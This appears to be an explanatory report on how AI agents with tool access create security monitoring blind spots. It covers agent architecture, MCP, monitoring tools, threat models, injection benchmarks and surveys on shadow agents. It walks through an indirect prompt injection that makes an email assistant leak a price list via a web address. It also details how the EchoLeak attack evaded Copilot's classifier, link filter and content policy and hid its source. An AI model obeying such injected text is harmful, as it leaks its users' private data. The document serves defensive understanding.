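# Security monitoring blind spots created by the rapid adoption of AI agents

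## What is an AI agent, and how do organisations normally watch for data theft?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools to complete a task. A language model by itself only produces text, but once a program connects it to a mailbox, a file store or a payment system, that text can trigger actions there. Organisations are quickly connecting agents to their mail, files and business systems because an agent can look up a contract or sort an inbox without an employee taking each step. The same access makes an agent a possible route for data theft. Security teams watch for theft mainly through records of what people and ordinary programs do. A monitoring blind spot is any activity that those records leave out, or record in a way that doesn't show what happened.

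### The agent loop

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read an employee's incoming mail, search the company's shared files and load web addresses. It works with the permissions of the employee who uses it, so it can open whatever that employee can. An employee asks it to summarise what the supplier wrote about the late delivery and check it against the contract.

The program around the model sends it the request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to another program, in this case to search the mailbox for the supplier's name. The model only writes the call. The surrounding program runs it and adds the result, the text of two emails, to the model's input. Based on that text, the model writes a second call, to search the shared files for the contract. One of the emails mentions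 a carrier's tracking page, so the model also writes a call to load that address. When it has enough information, it writes the summary and the run ends. The employee typed one sentence and did not choose any of the three tool calls.

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical run into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer. In the middle stages, the model reads its input, draws on outside material and plans tool calls, which the program then runs. These stages can repeat, and how often depends on what the tools return, so developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

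A program can also use a language model and tools without being an agent in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, separates agents from "workflows", in which a developer fixes the order of steps in code. A workflow might always fetch the newest email, summarise it and file the summary in the same folder. In an agent, the model decides which tool to use next. This suits open-ended tasks, where nobody can predict the number of steps, but Schluntz and Zhang warn that it also brings higher costs and errors that compound from one step to the next. A security team can read a workflow's code to see which systems it will use, but an agent's code shows only which systems the agent could use.

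Unlike an agent, a chatbot only produces text for a person to read, and the person decides what to do with it. Six cyber security agencies from five countries similarly say in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that generative AI makes content for human use, while agentic AI also connects to other software so that it can act without a person stepping in. ChatGPT and Claude became known as chatbots, but both now connect to outside tools, so a product's name doesn't reliably show which of the two it is. The same chat window works as a chatbot when it answers a question about grammar and as an agent when it searches a calendar for a free afternoon.

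### The context window

Everything the model works from is in the context window, a single body of text that contains both instructions and retrieved material. By the end of the supplier task, the email assistant's window holds the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the employee's request, two emails, a contract and the text of a tracking page. The model retains nothing between steps, so the program supplies the accumulated text again each time, with the latest result at the end. Some agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier runs, and the program copies notes from it into the window when a new run needs them.

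The parts of this text come from people with very different levels of authority over the agent. The company chose the developer's instructions and the employee typed the request, but the supplier wrote the emails, and whoever runs the carrier's website wrote the tracking page. Programs usually label each part with its source, and developers train models to take the labels into account. However, the labels are themselves part of the text, and the model uses the same process to read a stranger's sentence as it does to read the company's.

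### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is software that links an agent to one outside system, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Developers used to write a separate connector for each AI product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard that lets one connector work with many products. Agents can also use tools without MCP. Many coding agents, for example, run commands on the computer where they work.

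The current Model Context Protocol specification, set out in *Architecture* (2026), divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application the employee uses, and it contains or calls the model. A server offers tools for one system. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. The email assistant would have one server for mail, another for the shared files and a third for loading web pages. When the model outputs a request for the contract, the host passes it through a client to the file server, which runs the search and returns the result.

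Under the protocol's design principles, a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full conversation history stays with the host, which also handles the user's consent and enforces the security boundaries between servers. So the file server in the example receives a search for the supplier's contract, but not the email that prompted the search or the sentence the employee typed.

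A tool call under the protocol is a short structured message that names the tool and gives its inputs, such as the words to search for. In the version of 28 July 2026, the header of the web request also contains the tool's name, so a gateway (a checkpoint for network traffic) can allow or block the call without opening the message. The same version dropped the session identifier that used to link a client's requests.

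The protocol has spread widely. In its release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads are a loose measure of adoption because automated build systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, and they don't show how many agents are in use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a directory of over 950 servers that Claude users can connect to, which is a more concrete sign of adoption. An administrator can authorise a connector once for a whole organisation, and employees in the right groups then find it already connected when they first log in.

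### How organisations watch for data theft

Most of the monitoring that companies own predates AI agents. An ordinary case of data theft shows what each part of that monitoring records. An employee who is about to join a competitor opens the customer list on a shared drive, saves a copy to a laptop and emails it to a private address.

Access management systems hold accounts, check sign-ins and assign the permissions that determine whether the employee may open the list. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* recommends collecting records that include successful and failed sign-ins, new accounts, and changes to group membership or user rights. In this case, the records show a normal sign-in by someone with permission to open the file.

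Organisations also keep audit logs, in which each system records who accessed or changed what, and when. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which restates for its staff a widely used control from NIST, the US standards body, says each entry should include at least the type of event, its time and place, its source, its outcome and the identity of whoever or whatever took part. Office suite logs can be detailed. CISA (2025), the US cyber security agency, describes Microsoft cloud logs that cover mail items accessed, mail items sent and the searches users run across mail and shared files. The departing employee would leave one entry for opening the list and another for sending the message.

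Endpoint detection and response (EDR) works on the laptop itself and watches running programs for signs of attack. Under the US government's product requirements, in NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), it must collect at least account logins, each program that starts, the code libraries programs load, and the names of files they create. EDR would record the new copy of the customer list. An analyst can also use it to stop a running program or quarantine the machine.

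Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content as it leaves the organisation. Microsoft says its product looks for keywords and for patterns such as the layout of a card number, runs validation checks on the matches, looks for supporting evidence nearby in the text, and uses machine learning for content that simple patterns can't describe. Each rule specifies a kind of content and a situation, such as 95 social security numbers in an email to someone outside the organisation. When a rule matches, the software can warn the sender, block the message, or block it unless the sender gives a reason. DLP can therefore block the email containing the customer list if the list includes a kind of data that the company has written a rule for.

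Central log analysis (SIEM) gathers these separate records in one place. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured system compares the records with a baseline of normal activity, applies rules to them and raises an alert when something stands out. It also collects network records, including the connections a firewall allowed or refused, the web addresses requested through a proxy (a relay for web traffic), and the sender, recipients, subject and attachment names of each email. An analyst could write a rule that raises an alert for a combination of events that are unremarkable alone, such as an employee opening an unusual number of customer files and, within the hour, emailing an attachment to an address the company has never written to.

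### Threat models

Security teams use a threat model to decide which of these records to collect and what the rules should look for. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system or a single piece of data. In practice, a threat model lists the assets worth protecting, the attackers who might want them, the entry points those attackers could use, and the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from one party's control into another's. Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modelling, found that some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant and now prefers "boundary", as he explains in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*.

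For the email assistant a first draft of the list might look like this.

| Part of the threat model | In the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | The employee's mail, the shared files, and the permissions that open both |
| Attackers | Anyone who can send the employee an email or publish a page the assistant may load; a dishonest employee |
| Entry points | The text of messages and attachments, shared documents with outside authors, web pages, the descriptions that come with third-party tools |
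| Trust boundaries | Where outside text enters the context window; where a tool call leaves the host for a server; where a web request leaves the company |

Before the assistant arrived, a threat model for the company's mail system would have listed much the same assets but fewer entry points: malicious attachments, links to fake login pages and stolen passwords. The wording of an email mattered only because it might fool a person. Once an agent reads the mail, the wording itself becomes an entry point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say more generally that every component of an agent, including its tools, data sources and memory, gives an attacker another place to try.

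### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a model's context window to make the model act against the intentions of the people who run or use the system. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's own input. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a financial agent to drop its privacy rules and print other customers' card numbers. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts the instructions into material that the agent will later read, so the person using the agent may be innocent. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to search a mailbox, and one of the emails it retrieves contains a false report that the search has failed and a request to delete a project folder. An outsider would need little more than an employee's email address to try this against the company's email assistant. The instructions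 could also direct the assistant to use the shared files and the tool that loads web addresses, which together offer a way to send data out.

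## How does a prompt injection make an agent leak data?

### The path of a leak

Suppose a competitor wants the company's price list and knows one employee's email address. The competitor sends that employee an otherwise ordinary email about delivery dates, but includes a paragraph instructing the email assistant to find the price list and send its contents to a website the competitor controls. The competitor can hide this paragraph from human readers or leave it visible near the end of a long message.

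The mail system delivers the email because it has no malicious attachment and no link to a fake login page. No data has leaked at this point, and the email is just text in a mailbox until the assistant retrieves it.

A few days later the employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's messages about deliveries. The mailbox search returns the competitor's email along with the others, and the injected paragraph enters the context window next to the employee's request.

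The model bases its next step on all of that text. Normally it would write the summary, but if the injection succeeds, it instead writes a call to search the shared files for the price list. The same email can change the model's next step in one run and have no effect in another.

The file server's access check lets the assistant open the price list because the assistant works with the employee's permissions. The competitor does not have to steal a password or break an access rule. Security engineers call the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

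The price list is now in the context window, and the remaining step is egress, the movement of data out of the company's systems. The assistant can load web addresses, and loading one sends the site's server the path and any other text that follows the site's name. The model therefore writes a call to load an address on the competitor's site, with the prices included in the address. The page that comes back can be blank, since the competitor reads the prices in the server's log of requests. The Silent Egress experiment tested leaks through web requests of this kind.

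Finally the assistant writes the summary of deliveries. The employee gets a correct answer to the question and has no reason to look further.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with a request in hidden text for the last month of internal messages. An attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes, without choosing the victims carefully, and wait for agents to summarise it.

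### The three leak conditions

The competitor's plan required the assistant to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and it needed all three. Willison calls these leak conditions the "lethal trifecta" and argues, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), that every system that combines them will have the same security problem.

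The leak requires access to private data. If the company used the assistant only to read press releases and public web pages, a competitor could still plant instructions on one of those pages. The assistant might even load the competitor's address, but it would have nothing confidential to put in it. Disconnecting the shared files wouldn't be enough to remove this access, because the mailbox also contains private data.

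If the assistant could still access private files and email reports to customers, but read only text that employees wrote, the competitor could not get any text into its context window. Outside text is hard to exclude, however, because it also arrives through shared documents and the descriptions of third-party tools. If the agent has a memory, a note from an earlier run can carry outside text into a run that reads no outside material itself.

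In the last case, the assistant reads outside mail and private files but can only show plain text to the employee. The injected paragraph might still make the assistant search for the price list, and prices that nobody asked for might appear in the summary, but only the employee would see them. Finding every way data can leave is difficult because many functions send data as a side effect, such as loading a page, displaying an image from an outside site, or adding an outside guest to a calendar entry.

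Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of leak, but the agent can still do other harm. For example, an agent that can delete a project folder can do damage without being able to send data out. Removing a condition also makes the assistant less useful, since the company wanted it because it could compare a supplier's email with a private contract.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, met all three conditions. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the mail and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could use an email to make it leak that material. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral,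 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

An outsider could carry out the attack by emailing an employee who had Copilot, provided the email got through the ordinary spam filter. The email was likely to get through because it contained only text. The attacker needed no account in the organisation and no direct access to Copilot.

Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything in it. Before answering a question, Copilot searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The attack worked only if the employee used Copilot and this search picked out the attacker's email. According to Willison, Aim Labs made that more likely by filling the email with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as leave of absence.

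Microsoft had several defences. One was a classifier, a program trained to recognise and block prompt injection in incoming text. Aim Labs got the email past it by phrasing the message as a business request to its human recipient, without mentioning an AI system.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the injected instructions had it write the stolen data into a web address in its answer. Copilot's output filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites. It detected the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting language of Copilot's answers, but missed a less common one.

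A link would have leaked the data only if the employee clicked on it. Aim Labs instead used an image, which the chat window fetches automatically when it displays an answer. A content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load material, blocked the attacker's site but allowed a Microsoft Teams domain. A service on that domain would fetch other addresses on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

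The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it. An employee who looked closely would have seen something like a broken image.

Access permissions did not prevent the leak, because Copilot opened only what the employee was entitled to open. The classifier had to recognise a hostile purpose in ordinary business language, which people can phrase in endless ways. The link filter and the list of allowed sites had gaps that a developer can find and close. A stricter list would have stopped the automatic leak regardless of what the email said or Copilot wrote, because the browser would not have fetched the image. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that several defences can fail together, but weaker evidence that nothing could have stopped the leak.

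Reddy and Gujral classify the flaw as critical. An outsider without credentials could obtain internal material, and the victim would see no sign of it. The damage in each case had some limit. In the instructions Willison quotes, the attacker asked for the most sensitive item in the material Copilot was already working from, so the loss depended partly on what the employee had asked about.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fully fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so the known leaks are the researchers' own demonstrations.

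On the day EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison wrote that he had seen the same basic attack, with private data hidden in a link, in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production is therefore too broad. Aim Labs' advance was to make the attack work without a click. Aim Labs also proposed the term "LLM Scope violation" for an outsider's text that draws on other parts of the context window, but Willison saw no need for it because he considered this to have always been the core of prompt injection.

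In 2026, after EchoLeak was fixed, researchers reported two more such flaws in Microsoft's assistants, called Reprompt and SearchLeak.

### Can a model keep instructions apart from data?

Microsoft could close the gaps in its link filter, but the model behind Copilot still received an outsider's text and the company's own as a single input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases to argue that this part of the problem may never go away.

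SQL injection belongs to an older family of flaws in which a system treats data as instructions. Programs use SQL to send commands to many databases. If a website builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the surname box, the visitor can type SQL there and the database will run it. Security teams have known about this attack for nearly thirty years, and David C observes that many of them assume prompt injection is the same thing in a new place.

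Databases can solve the problem because the engine carries out commands but only stores data or uses it in a query. In a parameterised query, the website sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The engine treats anything in the gap as a surname, even if it looks exactly like a command, so a visitor can't get a command to run by trying different strings.

David C then argues that a language model has no comparable distinction. The model takes the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It receives both a developer's instruction and a stranger's email as tokens. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but nothing in the model's basic operation separates it from the developer's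 instructions.

Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan it for signs of an attack. David C says that all of these defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. On this view, they can make a successful prompt injection less likely, but they don't rule it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection.

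David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. With a language model, they can only reduce the chance of confusion and the harm it does. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong choice.

It is debatable whether the way language models work limits what training can achieve. They have no built-in rules of grammar either, yet they learn to write grammatical sentences almost every time. In principle, they could learn just as reliably to ignore instructions in a retrieved email. Willison's statement that models are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens" is too strong as a description of their behaviour, since current models ignore most injected instructions in tests.

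But an attacker looks for wording that a model's training failed to cover, while nobody searches for the rare sentence that will make a model get its grammar wrong. A model can therefore be very reliable on average and still fail against a persistent attacker. This is the main disagreement between the two sides. Defenders of training can point to falling failure rates, and David C can answer that a model that fails less often still doesn't enforce a boundary.

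The case for training has become stronger since David C wrote. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 controlled a web browser in the company's own software. According to the same article, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The test result is strong, but it covers a particular set of attacks and doesn't show whether a new one would succeed.

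A developer can accept that the model is confusable and place the boundary outside it, in ordinary code that separates data from commands or limits what the agent may do. David C recommends this too. The argument about models obeying a stranger's text doesn't show that every leak is unavoidable, because an agent with no way to send data out can't leak by the path described above, however confused its model becomes.

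David C worries that developers will learn about prompt injection late, as they did with SQL injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few of them had protection, and better defaults came after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't account for prompt injection.

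### How often models follow injected instructions

Developers now publish measurements of how vulnerable their models are to prompt injection in system cards, which report a model's test results. The figures vary greatly with the testing method. A fixed test reuses known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the model responds, which is closer to what a determined person would do.

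Many of the known attacks come from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one at the security firm Gray Swan, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing, much as the EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. Every model failed at least some of the time.

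Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks of this kind. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 attempts, and 1.0% with 15. Among models from other companies, the lowest success rate at 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

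These figures are encouraging for the email assistant, which calls tools. The benchmark reports results for such agents separately from those that write code or operate a screen, and with tool use, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. The comparison with rival models is less reliable, because Anthropic chose what to publish and Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

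Fixed tests also become outdated. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the September card, the rate is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Anthropic also changed other test conditions, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. A buyer who relied on the earlier figure would have expected less than half the September rate.

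Anthropic ran its adaptive tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through trial and error. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 in those tests and in a browser test that reused attacks developed against an older Claude model. The extra safeguards are "probes", which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The safeguards in the browser test also include a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call.

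| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, without → with extra safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser, attacks made for an older model | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

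The stronger attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios. Even with the probes switched on, it succeeded at least once in 36 of them, and in all 40 when the target was Opus 5. Opus 5 had a perfect score in the earlier browser test, so a model's result in one kind of test is a poor guide to its result in another.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the evaluation, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent. That is a fair reason to expect lower success rates in practice, but it is less reassuring for widely used products, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

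Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse for hacking pass suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model. All the successful attacks happened in those requests, and none in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks in the other requests, though, because the requests that set off the safeguards may have contained the more aggressive attacks. Still, the results show that a control for one danger can increase another, and that a company may not know which model is reading its mail at a given moment.

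The perfect browser score is also compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios, or one in 37. When a test finds no successful attacks in n independent trials, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit for the true success rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, and here n is 110. This limit doesn't apply to other types of attack, which the test didn't measure.

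Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with a newer version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September figures are for a model that was among the most capable in autumn 2026, and many organisations run agents on older or cheaper models.

### Why low rates still matter

A success rate of 1% sounds small, but an attacker can send more than one email. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the probability of at least one success is

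1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% at 69 attempts. The results for other rates are as follows.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a model becomes ten times more resistant to prompt injection, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps when each attempt takes effort or risks discovery, but much less when the attempts are automated emails. A parameterised query, by contrast, blocks SQL injection however often the attacker tries.

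Real attempts are not fully independent, so repeated attacks succeed less often than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, success would be practically certain within 200 independent attempts, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

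The likely reason is that an average hides large differences between situations. If 10% of attacks succeed against one company's agent and none succeed against the agents of nine other companies, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one of the ten companies at random and tries a hundred times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, not the 63% the formula gives, because nine of the ten agents never fail. The formula gives a fair estimate for one agent with a known, steady rate, but it overstates the danger when the rate is an average over very different agents.

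Dependence between attempts also makes the worst case larger when many people use the same agent. Suppose an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes and the success rate is 1%. On average ten agents will leak data, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, at least one agent will almost certainly leak, and the total will probably be close to ten. If all the agents respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none leaks and a 1% chance that all thousand do. A company whose staff share one assistant with one configuration is probably somewhere between these two cases, and it can't work out its worst case from the average success rate alone.

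Attackers can also learn from failure and change the wording, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed than the last. But every extra attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls and respond to them, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

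## Why does the deployment of agents outrun threat models and controls?

A security team can notice a failed injection attempt only on an agent it knows about. Many organisations don't have a complete list of their agents and are adding agents faster than they add monitoring. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and most of the companies that funded them sell agent security products. Some of the results are still reliable, but others, including the most quoted ones, are not.

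### What organisations know about their agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit that promotes good security practice, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 68% said they had high visibility into their agents. Yet 82% had discovered at least one shadow agent (an agent that the security or IT team had not known about) in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. If both percentages are shares of all respondents, at least half claimed high visibility and had also found a shadow agent. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

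The Alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents overstates the survey results. Respondents reported agents they had already found, and companies that search carefully will find more agents than companies that don't search at all. The 82% figure therefore doesn't measure how many shadow agents remain, but it is good evidence that a team can feel well informed and still have an incomplete list.

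*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), another of the Alliance's surveys, for the identity software company Strata, found that 21% of organisations kept a registry of agents that updated in real time and 32% had records that didn't update in real time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all their environments.

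The Alliance ran a third survey with the agent security company Zenity and collected 445 responses in September and November 2025. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Respondents must have known of these agents to count them, so not all of them are shadow agents in the strict sense. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The full survey report, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), found that 5% of organisations used a single agent platform and 43% used four or more.

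Pentera, which sells security testing, commissioned a survey of 300 security chiefs and other senior security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 66% said they had limited visibility into how many AI systems their organisation was using, 33% had good visibility but thought unapproved AI was likely, and 1% had no visibility. Nobody claimed full visibility, but the only answer offering it also required the respondent to say that there was no unapproved AI, which a careful security chief would hesitate to promise. The question covered every kind of AI system, including chatbots.

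Two surveys commissioned by the identity company Okta found different levels of confidence in AI visibility. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), based on answers from March, 90% of 292 executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), completed in June, only 47% of 306 security chiefs and other security executives were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment. The lower figure may reflect the second group's greater knowledge of security, but that group was also asked a harder question.

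In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Because the same people answered both questions, the effect of the wording is clearer here. People can answer a general question about visibility from a general impression, while a question about every agent or every action concerns something they would have to produce after a leak.

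The March survey also covered 492 knowledge workers, 52% of whom had used AI tools at work without approval. Okta contrasts this with the executives' 90% confidence. But the published method doesn't link the workers to the executives' companies, so the contrast doesn't show that any particular executive was wrong. All the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the rate of unapproved use is higher than it would be among workers in general.

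Usage data avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what people believe about their own company. The 80% in Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) comes from records of agents that people built with Microsoft's simple agent-building tools and used in November 2025. An agent counted as active if it ran or answered someone at least once in 28 days, so the figure shows how many companies had started using agents, not how much they relied on them. The same article states that 29% of employees had turned to unsanctioned agents, but that number comes from a survey of data security professionals, not employees in general.

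*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports data from Nudge Security, which tracks the AI tools in its customers' systems. The median organisation with any agents had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two platforms, each with its own administration page and permission rules. Nudge Security's customers may not be typical, since they have already bought a product for finding such tools.

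### Why incident rates range from 47% to 88%

The surveys differ much more on how often something goes wrong. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year. The sample was 750 technology executives in the US and UK (Gravitee, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*). A newer Gravitee survey put the rate at 52% (DIGIT, *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm working for the security company Cequence, asked 202 IT and security leaders a different question and got a figure of 65% (SecurityInfoWatch, *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*).

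| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, December 2025 | 750 technology executives | Agent-related security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Zorz, published October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI-related security issue or warning sign | 75% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Agent-related incident | 65% |
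| Cequence, published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | Agent acting outside its intended scope, including near misses | 65% |
| Okta, March 2026 | 292 executives | AI-related security issue or close call | 58% |
| DIGIT on Gravitee, published November 2026 | 900 technology leaders | Agent-related security or privacy incident | 52% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |

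Chance doesn't explain a range this wide. If the samples were random, even the smallest would give a result within about seven percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time.

Definitions explain more of the difference between the rates. The two highest rates include suspicions and warning signs, while the two lowest come from questions about incidents alone. In the Cequence survey, the 65% combines the 29% of companies where an agent's action had a measurable effect, such as exposed data or a financial loss, with the 36% where somebody caught the problem before it did damage. Counting only harm would have produced less than half the headline rate. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* gives the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would reduce the harmful cases to about 19% of companies, but the two parts add up to 65% only if both are shares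 of the whole sample.

The samples also differ in ways that change the result. Each rate is the share of companies with at least one incident, so a survey that includes more heavy users of agents tends to find a higher rate. If every agent independently had a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with seven agents would have about a 7% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 150 equally safe agents would have a 78% chance.

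The sponsors benefit from high numbers, which affects both what they ask and how they describe the answers. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said agents exceeded their intended permissions occasionally or sometimes, and 8% said they never did. Zenity's chief executive then called such violations routine for nine in ten organisations, a figure that appears to include everyone who didn't answer "never". Details also get lost when other publications repeat a number. For example, OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* repeats Gravitee's 88% without the word "suspected".

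Some results are hard to reconcile, even within a single survey. In Gravitee's newer survey, 58% of respondents reported revoking an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 52% reported an incident in the past year. The 58% may refer to a smaller group or a longer period. Gravitee's survey also found that 6% of respondents said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, whereas 26% of the companies in Okta's June survey could do so within minutes.

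The fall in Gravitee's rate from 88% to 52% is therefore not evidence that agents became safer during 2026. None of the seven rates measures data theft by prompt injection. Gravitee's examples of incidents include agents deleting databases or acting on outdated information, which can happen without an attacker.

These objections leave a more modest conclusion, that problems with agents are common enough for companies to expect them, though nobody knows the rate per agent. The evidence that organisations have incomplete knowledge of their agents is much stronger. Surveys with different sponsors and samples found this, and in two of them, respondents who claimed good visibility in general also gave a specific answer that cast doubt on the claim. All the sponsors benefit from this conclusion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

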